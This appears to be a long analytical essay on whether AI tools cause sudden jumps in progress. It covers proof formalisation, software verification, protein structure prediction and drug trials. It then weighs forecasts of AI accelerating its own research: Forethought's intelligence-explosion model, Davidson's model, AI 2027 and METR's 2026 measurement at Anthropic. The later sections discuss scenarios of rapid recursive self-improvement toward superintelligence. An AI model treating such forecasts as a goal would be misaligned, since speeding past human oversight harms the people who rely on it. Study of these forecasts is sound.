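The science reporter 韩 (2026) writes in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that 15 people took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early part of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's original proof is 255 pages long, so at that pace 15,000 pages would take about 350 years. In 2026 a group based at Tsinghua University used AI to formalise that theorem and three others in about seven months, working from 1,037 pages of books and papers. The group would need a little over eight years to formalise 15,000 pages at the same rate.

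Axiom's result is therefore centuries ahead of the human pace but only about eight years ahead of the pace another AI-assisted team reached that summer. Pages are a rough measure, since some are much harder to formalise than others. A team also usually speeds up once it has built the basic definitions. Still, the comparison shows that people exploited part of the gap before anyone exploited all of it. But people had little time to prepare. In early September the Tsinghua group still considered the full classification a very long way off, and Axiom announced it less than eight weeks later.

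Checking was more useful here than it was for Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians announced that the classification was complete in 1983, but one important gap remained until 2004, when two of them filled it with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Axiom's agents found many small errors and 34 notable departures from the published arguments. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains that a key claim in a 1986 proof of the theorem was false. Axiom worked with two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to prove a new theorem that closed the resulting gap.

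So people suddenly had what they wanted, a proof they could rely on. The list of simple groups stayed the same, and the one new theorem repaired an argument whose conclusion was already known. Other AI systems have discovered new mathematics, including in work on the Riemann hypothesis, but neither of these projects measures how fast AI can make such discoveries.

Faster checking may still help with discovery. Anthropic reports that Claude often writes partial formal proofs while looking for new results, apparently to test whether an idea works. Buzzard expects mathematicians to formalise new research as they produce it. If they do, the tools will let people confirm new results faster, even after the backlog of old proofs runs out.

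### Proving that software will not crash

Programmers can also prove properties of code, but this has been far too expensive for most software. The usual comparison is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about 435 lines per person-year. The proof is 23 times as long as the program.

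Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) forecast that AI would make machine-checked proofs common. A model's invalid proofs do little harm, because the checker rejects them and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. They turned each test into a statement that Claude had to prove for every possible input.

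EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each program built from a test exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, too many for ordinary testing to try them all. The project took a few weeks.

Dividing seL4's 20 person-years by Claude's few weeks doesn't give a valid speed-up, because the two efforts proved different things. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says. Claude's proofs mostly show that a program does not fail in certain ways, so a library that always gave the wrong answer could pass. They also cover only the tested entry points of each library, and they assume a model of a RISC-V computer running one thread at a time. Claude failed on some targets, and others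 needed repairs before it could prove anything about them.

RISC-V is also easier to model than the x86 processors in most desktop computers and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the complete behaviour of one x86 program on Linux. This suggests that verification is feasible on the harder processors too, but verifying one program is a much smaller task than verifying 123 libraries.

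In a more demanding project, *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove several security properties of the unmodified code behind Signal, a private messaging service. One is that somebody who steals a user's current keys can't read that user's earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a computer checked all of them. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and state what "secure" means. The agents needed human guidance to write those statements.

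Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is now the specification, because even a perfect proof won't help if the specification leaves out something important. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but the library project supports their argument. Claude could prove statements about so many libraries in a few weeks partly because programmers had spent years writing the fuzz tests that supplied those statements. Nothing similar exists for most of what people want software to do.

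A proof makes people safer only once they use the code it covers. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will reduce the cost of proofs but that organisations may still be slow to adopt verified software. The number of programs with machine-checked proofs has jumped, but it is harder to say how much safer ordinary users are, especially since few of them run these libraries on RISC-V processors.

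### Finding flaws and fixing them

During the library project, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Some of these bugs had been in widely used code for years, so they are a backlog too.

The slow steps come after the AI has found a flaw. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues checked their agent's findings in popular Python packages extensively by hand before reporting them. When they described the work, they were still reporting bugs, and developers had patched several. Maintainers also have to make sure that a fix doesn't break other programs, and users have to install it. Many open-source maintainers are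 volunteers who can't work twice as many hours when the number of reports doubles.

Suppose researchers find 10 flaws a month in a set of programs, and maintainers, who have time to fix 20, fix them all. If AI raises the number found to 500, discovery becomes fifty times faster but repairs only double, so 480 flaws are added to a backlog each month. This is another case of Amdahl's law, except that speeding up one step also creates a backlog at the slower one.

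A good measure of progress would be the number of serious flaws fixed per month before and after the AI tools arrived. Finding more flaws does not in itself improve security, and it could even reduce security for a while if attackers find the same flaws before maintainers fix them.

AI can also write repairs, as Claude did for the libraries, but that helps only if someone trusts the repairs enough to accept them without a long review. A formal proof that a repair is safe might shorten the review, so progress on software proofs could eventually ease this bottleneck too.

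### Protein structures and new drugs

Biology had a similar jump several years earlier. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids. The chain folds into a complicated shape that largely determines what the protein does. Researchers worked out the first protein structure in the late 1950s. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that decades of experiments had yielded structures for about 100,000 different proteins, and that a single structure took months to years.

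AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, often within minutes. In the year or so to July 2022, DeepMind and its partners published more than 200 million predicted structures, covering 2,000 times as many proteins as experiments had.

The count overstates the gain in useful knowledge, because many of the 200 million proteins are close relatives of one another and some predictions are poor. Coverage of human proteins is a better measure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool et al., 2021) found that experiments had covered 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, whereas AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58 per cent, including 36 per cent with very high confidence. So the share with a usable structure perhaps tripled, which is a remarkable advance for a single tool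 but much smaller than a factor of 2,000.

Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even very confident predictions were sometimes wrong in places. The paper's title calls the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experimental work but don't replace it.

AlphaFold could hardly have come much earlier, because it learned from the structures that experimenters had spent those decades collecting. Similarly, Claude used Wiles's proof, and the software project used old fuzz tests. The slow period produced both the backlog and the material that made the fast tool possible.

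Many people hoped that getting protein structures faster would speed up drug development, and the early steps can be quick. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, started from a predicted structure of a protein linked to liver cancer. They found a molecule that binds to it within 30 days, after making only seven compounds. Such a molecule may still need years of work before patients can take it.

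The evidence from trials is less encouraging. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety. This is well above the usual rate. About 40 per cent passed the second phase, which gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works. This is close to the historical average. The sample was small, and the drugs came from many kinds of AI besides AlphaFold.

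Even perfect structure prediction would save only part of the time it takes to develop a drug. Suppose development takes 12 years, including one year to find the protein's structure and a first promising molecule. If AI makes that year's work a hundred times faster, the drug still takes about 11 years. A larger benefit would have to come from choosing better drugs, so that fewer fail late in development, and the phase II trial results don't yet show that benefit.

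### Which conditions each case met

The table applies the five conditions for a jump to these cases. Most entries are judgements, and a specialist might change a few.

| Case | Much faster tool? | Little carried over before? | Sudden opening? | Gap unused earlier? | No other slow step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking old mathematical proofs | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for the check itself |
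| Proving software safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No: specifications and adoption |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Only for finding | No | Probably | No | No: review and repair |
| Predicting protein structures | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, for a prediction |
| Developing new drugs | Only for early steps | Partly | No | Partly | No: trials |

The last column best distinguishes the successes from the disappointments. A proof checker can fully verify a proof without human review, and a predicted structure is complete as soon as the computation finishes. Security and medicine require other people to act, and they work about as fast as before.

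The fourth column is less clear. Programmers had used fuzz tests to find flaws for years before they used AI, and earlier programs could predict some protein structures. The gains were still large, so a good enough new tool can produce a substantial jump even when people have already exploited part of the gap.

The numbers of lines of proof and predicted structures rose enormously, partly because machines can produce both in bulk. People wanted reliable mathematics, secure software and effective drugs, but only reliable mathematics has clearly made a sudden advance.

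These cases are a biased sample. Most of the reports come from the companies that built the tools, and a team whose agents make no progress on an old proof has little reason to announce it. Anthropic described its failed first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, but only after a later attempt had worked. If twenty teams had tried similar projects and three had succeeded, the public record might look much as it does now.

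A fairer test would choose the backlogs before anyone knew which ones AI could clear. Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems to formalise comes close, because it is about twenty years old. *FLT*, a post on Buzzard's blog Xena, points out that Fermat's Last Theorem was the only one still without a formal proof. Claude therefore cleared only one theorem from this list in its 11 days, although it was probably the hardest.

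## Whether AI that speeds up AI research meets the conditions

AI companies can use their models to do AI research. Their researchers build a better model by writing programs, running experiments and deciding what to try next, and that model then does some of this work. AI is the later, faster tool in this loop, and AI research is the work it speeds up.

The loop differs from clearing a backlog because the tool gets better as people use it. In the model of the potters, this would be like each manual also making the next potter learn faster, so that $F$ rises with each cycle. Progress might then keep accelerating instead of settling at a new pace. But improvements become harder to find, and some steps, such as training a model, may stay slow.

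### What each doubling of research has to yield

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, reduces the loop to a simple model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In this model, AI can do all the work of AI research, and the supply of computer chips then stops growing. After that, progress can come only from software, which here means everything except the chips, including training methods, training data and the programs around an AI model.

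Suppose the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce doubles each time.

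Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers write those in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If this pattern never changed, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Forethought calls this kind of accelerating progress a software intelligence explosion.

What matters is whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much research as the last. Forethought uses a number, $r$, for how many times software doubles whenever the total amount of past research doubles. Each doubling of software then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers share the work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

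$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}.$$

If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If $r$ is 3, each takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days. If $r$ is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Starting from the same one-month doubling, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year, so a loop that is slowing down could still produce very fast progress for a while.

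Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Forethought collects these central estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning from limited data | 1.6 |
| SAT solving | 3.5 |

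Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these, but the estimate for it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also allows for two things the figures miss. Developers can combine better training with better ways of using a finished model, and some improvements give a model new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for old ones. Each might double $r$, and Forethought puts $r$ at roughly 1 to 4.

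### Limited computing and months of training

All of those estimates come from periods when computers were also getting faster. Some of the gains may have depended on faster computers, either because a method works well only at large scale or because researchers needed big experiments to find it. Forethought therefore lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the supply of chips is fixed.

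If $r$ is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so if the first takes one month, the first four take 15 months. If $r$ is 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, and all the doublings together would fit into three and a half months. We can't tell from the model which case is closer to the truth, because the likely values of $r$ lie on both sides of 1.

Forethought suggests several ways to get more out of the same chips. With better software, each experiment needs less computing, so researchers can run more of them. They can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones. With so much labour available, AI researchers could look for mistakes before every experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little computing, such as better instructions for a finished model. These suggestions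 are plausible, but extrapolating from small models misled OpenAI's researchers in 2020.

Training time is the other obstacle. If every generation of AI required a two-month training run, there could be at most six generations a year, however fast the AI researchers worked. Forethought answers that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If better methods make training 30 times as efficient, developers can finish in a third of the time and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing. If the first run took two months and each later run took two thirds as long as the one before, all the runs together would take six months.

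Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. But in the thirtyfold example, about a third of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) is used to shorten the training run, leaving less to make the model more capable. So $r$ may need to be somewhat above 1 for progress to accelerate, unless developers find ways to improve a model without retraining it.

### Software, chip design and chip production

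AI could also speed up its own development by designing better chips or by running the factories that make them. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) expects the change to be most sudden in software:

| | Software | Chip design | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before AI benefits | About three months for a new model, less for later adjustments | Many months | Years |
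| Kind of work | All on computers, with plenty of data | All on computers, but more varied and with less data | Mostly physical |
| First speed-up | 2 to 20 times | 2 to 4 times, with a very fast but narrow designer | Probably the smallest |

When Forethought was writing, a leading AI company had only a few hundred people working on software research. Once AI can do their jobs, the company could have the equivalent of millions of researchers without building anything. By contrast, a new chip factory takes years to build, even if AI designs it.

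The figure for chip design comes from interviews with specialists, who imagined an AI that designs chips a hundred times as fast as people do. They thought hardware would then improve only two to four times as fast, since design is just one of the steps. Forethought calls the estimates for software very speculative.

The change may be gradual even in software. Research consists of many tasks, and AI learns to do some of them long before others. Companies start using each partial tool as soon as it helps. So AI research largely fails the condition that nobody has already exploited the gap. Chip design and production might meet this condition better. If software improves very quickly first, AI could already be extremely capable when it starts work on chips, and progress there could change abruptly.

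### Davidson's model of gradual automation

Tom Davidson built this piecemeal automation into his 2023 compute-centric model. In the model, what an AI can do depends on *effective computing*, the computing that developers use to train it multiplied by the efficiency of their methods. Davidson's median guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task with 2020 methods would take $10^{36}$ arithmetic operations. He guessed that training AI to do a fifth of those tasks would take one ten-thousandth as many.

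Davidson's median estimate for crossing that gap was three years, which requires effective computing to grow about 22-fold a year. He expected growth of at least fivefold a year and thought a hundredfold was possible. The growth would come from higher spending by companies, better chips and methods, and AI doing a growing share of the research. He guessed that research would go about 1.3 times as fast if AI did 20 per cent of the research tasks, and 1.8 times as fast if it did 40 per cent. In his simulations, AI's help cut the time needed to cross the gap by a factor of about two and a half.

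AI takes over research tasks gradually, so the speed-up is spread over the whole transition. By the time AI learns the last research task, it has been doing most of the others for some time, and progress is already fast. Davidson still gave a 10 per cent chance that the transition would take less than three months, because the capability gap between its start and end might turn out to be small.

He expected the automation of AI research itself to start earlier and take longer. He gave only a 30 per cent chance that AI would go from doing a fifth of research tasks to doing all of them in under three years, and a 70 per cent chance that this would take under ten. At the time he doubted that AI could readily do even 1 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks.

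These estimates depended heavily on the guess of $10^{36}$. With $10^{31}$ instead, the chance of crossing the wider economy's gap in under a year rose from 25 to 40 per cent. Later models also predicted faster change, mainly because they concentrated on software. Davidson let spending, chips and software grow together, whereas Forethought holds the chips fixed and still thinks software might come to double every few days. *AI 2027*, a forecast from 2025, also leaves out growth in computing and arrives at much larger speed-ups than Davidson did.

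### The method of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors split the path to superintelligence into milestones. They estimate how long people would need to get from one to the next without help from AI, then divide that time by how much they think AI would speed up the work.

The first major milestone in *AI 2027* is a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task that a leading company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole job of the best human researcher. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is vastly better than that, and superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The table uses the median estimates that Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, collects in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The last column is calculated by simple division.

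| Step | Time at human speed | Speed-up at the start | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times | 5 months |

About 117 years of work shrink to 22 months. The forecast time is shorter because AI also improves during each step, reaching a 2,000-fold speed-up at the end. If the speed-up rises smoothly between milestones, the three steps take about ten months.

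The method makes it easy to see which assumptions matter, but most of the inputs are guesses. One author arrived at the 95-year estimate by reasoning informally from the size of the previous step. Newman admires the work but points out that the guesses build on one another, so the final date is much less certain than any single step.

### Whether the forecast bets against Amdahl's law

A speed-up of hundreds of times is possible only if nearly every part of the work gets faster. Newman imagines that AI research consists of 200 activities, and that AI is little or no help with ten of them. If those ten make up 1 per cent of the work, research can go at most a hundred times as fast. He thinks the real list is long and varied. It includes experiments, but also collecting data, managing training runs and judging whether a model's answers feel right.

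*AI 2027* anticipated this, arguing that an AI that ran experiments no faster than people do could still more than double the pace of research by choosing much better ones. Newman replies that strength in one skill won't make up for every bottleneck, and that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied differently in the comments. He argued that a superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, at least as good as the best people at everything that would otherwise hold up the work, and that it runs about 30 times as fast. Even if it were no better than a person at Newman's ten awkward activities, its speed would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. Newman agreed that his argument had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, but he still doubted that AI would reach them as quickly as forecast.

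Greenblatt's reply is correct, but partly because the definition of the milestone already excludes the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law still applies before the milestone, while AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. After full automation, computing remains slow, because an AI that thinks 30 times as fast can't make a chip finish an experiment 30 times as fast.

Greenblatt agrees that this is the important question. He thinks much better judgement about experiments might make the same chips more than a hundred times as useful. This is partly because he guesses that a company's best researchers already use computing about ten times as well as its typical ones, which is a long extrapolation from human differences. He also thinks *AI 2027* overestimates the speed-ups from AI, but that it overestimates how long humans would need for some of the work too. On balance, he expects a somewhat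 slower takeoff than it forecasts.

### Lambert's brakes

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, lists other factors that slow progress in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. Scores on a new test often shoot up because companies make training data that closely resembles it, so a steep rise may show where developers directed their effort rather than a general gain in ability. Much of research also consists of looking through data and following hunches, which a program that optimises a narrow score may never learn to do. Lambert's own team once found, by what he considers luck, that a small set of artificial instructions improved a model's mathematics.

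He also expects training in physical and other unfamiliar settings to progress as slowly as robotics. Companies are so short of computing power that he doubts they would give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI researchers. In 2025, he predicted that AI would improve a great deal without an obvious acceleration.

A commenter replied that *AI 2027* already allows for messy research. It assumes only a fivefold speed-up from AI that can program, and larger ones only from AI that can do the whole job, including the parts that rely on hunches. The commenter also thought that AI researchers could pay for themselves. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year, so anyone who made it fall faster would save a company enormous sums. But the commenter conceded that companies use much of their computing power for things other than research,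 which is some evidence that research yields less than enthusiasts think.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume that rapid growth lasts until AI is far beyond human ability. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, a few slow steps to hold back the rest, and growth to run into physical limits. He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

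Ideas do get harder to find. Drug companies developed more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

But progress slows only if ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows. Forethought's $r$ already accounts for this growing difficulty. Davidson estimated that $r$ had been about 7 for computing hardware, though this may be too high. So the decline in productivity that Thorstad cites is compatible with an $r$ far above 1. The chips could not do the research themselves, so they did not set off an explosion.

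Thorstad's evidence about intelligence is also hard to interpret. He notes that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress would look exponential if measured in odds.

Thorstad is more convincing about how long fast growth can last. In 1960 researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. The curve matched past data well, but population growth later slowed. Similarly, the philosopher David Chalmers argues for an explosion by citing the large effect of Alan Turing's early work on computers, but this example shows rapid growth only at the start of a field. Estimates of $r$ have the same weakness because they are based on past data, and Forethought accepts that $r$ must eventually fall to zero. Thorstad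 allows that diminishing returns may not prevent a short burst of progress. A burst of one or two years could matter a great deal even if nothing like a singularity followed.

### Reasoning models and the acceleration of 2024

AI progress has measurably sped up, though the first acceleration probably had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to only the earlier data on four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later results.

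Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: a general index of test scores, a mathematics index, and the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write a working program without outside tools, showed no acceleration. It included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The other three focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

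In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that its general index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. AI could do little research on its own at that time, and better training is enough to explain the acceleration.

### Code written and research done

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. They took about a fifth longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about a fifth faster. They also seem to have written more lines of code per task when they could use AI, probably 1.2 to 2.6 times as many. The slowdown is out of date because the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, but the finding that people misjudge their own speed is still useful.

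Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic says the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

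Eight times as much code may raise research output by much less than eight times. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that code and other work contribute equally, so that output is the square root of their product. If the other work doesn't speed up, eight times as much code raises output about 2.8 times. If half of the new code is padding or of little value, output only doubles. And if each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, even unlimited code can at most double output. But Claude now does some of the other work too, so the gains could be larger.

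Claude is best at tasks with a clear goal. When Anthropic asked successive models to make a small training program run faster, the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude's judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model proposed a better next step 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models improved on the researcher's choice only about 20 per cent of the time.

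Code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because its engineers produce more code than people can review. The company now has Claude check every change as well. It found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot service.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company offered the figure to help outsiders track how far AI is building its own successors. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thinks such shares are nearly useless for measuring acceleration, because having AI changes what work a company does. If Claude makes thousands of small repairs that nobody would otherwise have made, its share of the work rises, but the next model arrives no sooner.

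### METR's measurement at Anthropic

A better approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

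METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when Epoch AI dates the earlier acceleration, so the newer acceleration adds to that one. By AI Impacts' formula, though, almost two years of progress in one year is a discontinuity of just under a year, so Anthropic's progress has sped up but has not yet made a large jump.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from well-specified tasks, so Lambert's warning about test scores applies here too. Even so, his prediction of no obvious acceleration looks wrong, at least for tasks of this kind.

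METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

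In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97.

### How much faster researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Part of a model's improvement comes from growth in training computing, which AI assistants don't change. The rest comes from better methods, and finding those takes experiments as well as labour. If experiments and labour matter equally, her reasoning fits the formula

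$$A = c + (1-c)\sqrt{L},$$

where $A$ is the speed-up of progress as a whole, $L$ is the speed-up of researchers, and $c$ is the share of earlier progress that came from training computing. If $c$ is a half, doubling the pace takes researchers who work nine times as fast. If $c$ is a third, it takes about six times. Cotra raises her estimate to roughly ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

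The result is sensitive to METR's figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, then by the same formula, researchers would need to be only about three times as fast. That is close to the 2.8 calculated from the code figures, though those figures come from a few months earlier.

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The formula suggests that this would be difficult if computing power for experiments keeps growing at its old rate. With $c$ at a half, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to double the old pace of progress, and 49 times as fast to quadruple it. AI might make them that fast, but each further doubling of the pace would require them to speed up by another factor of about five. They would need less speed if AI also learned to choose much better experiments, as Greenblatt expects.

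Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the speed-up so far comes mainly from AI that helps people. According to Globaia's summary, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic see "signs of life". Forethought's threshold applies only once AI can do all the research, so a doubling that still depends on human researchers can't show whether $r$ is above 1.
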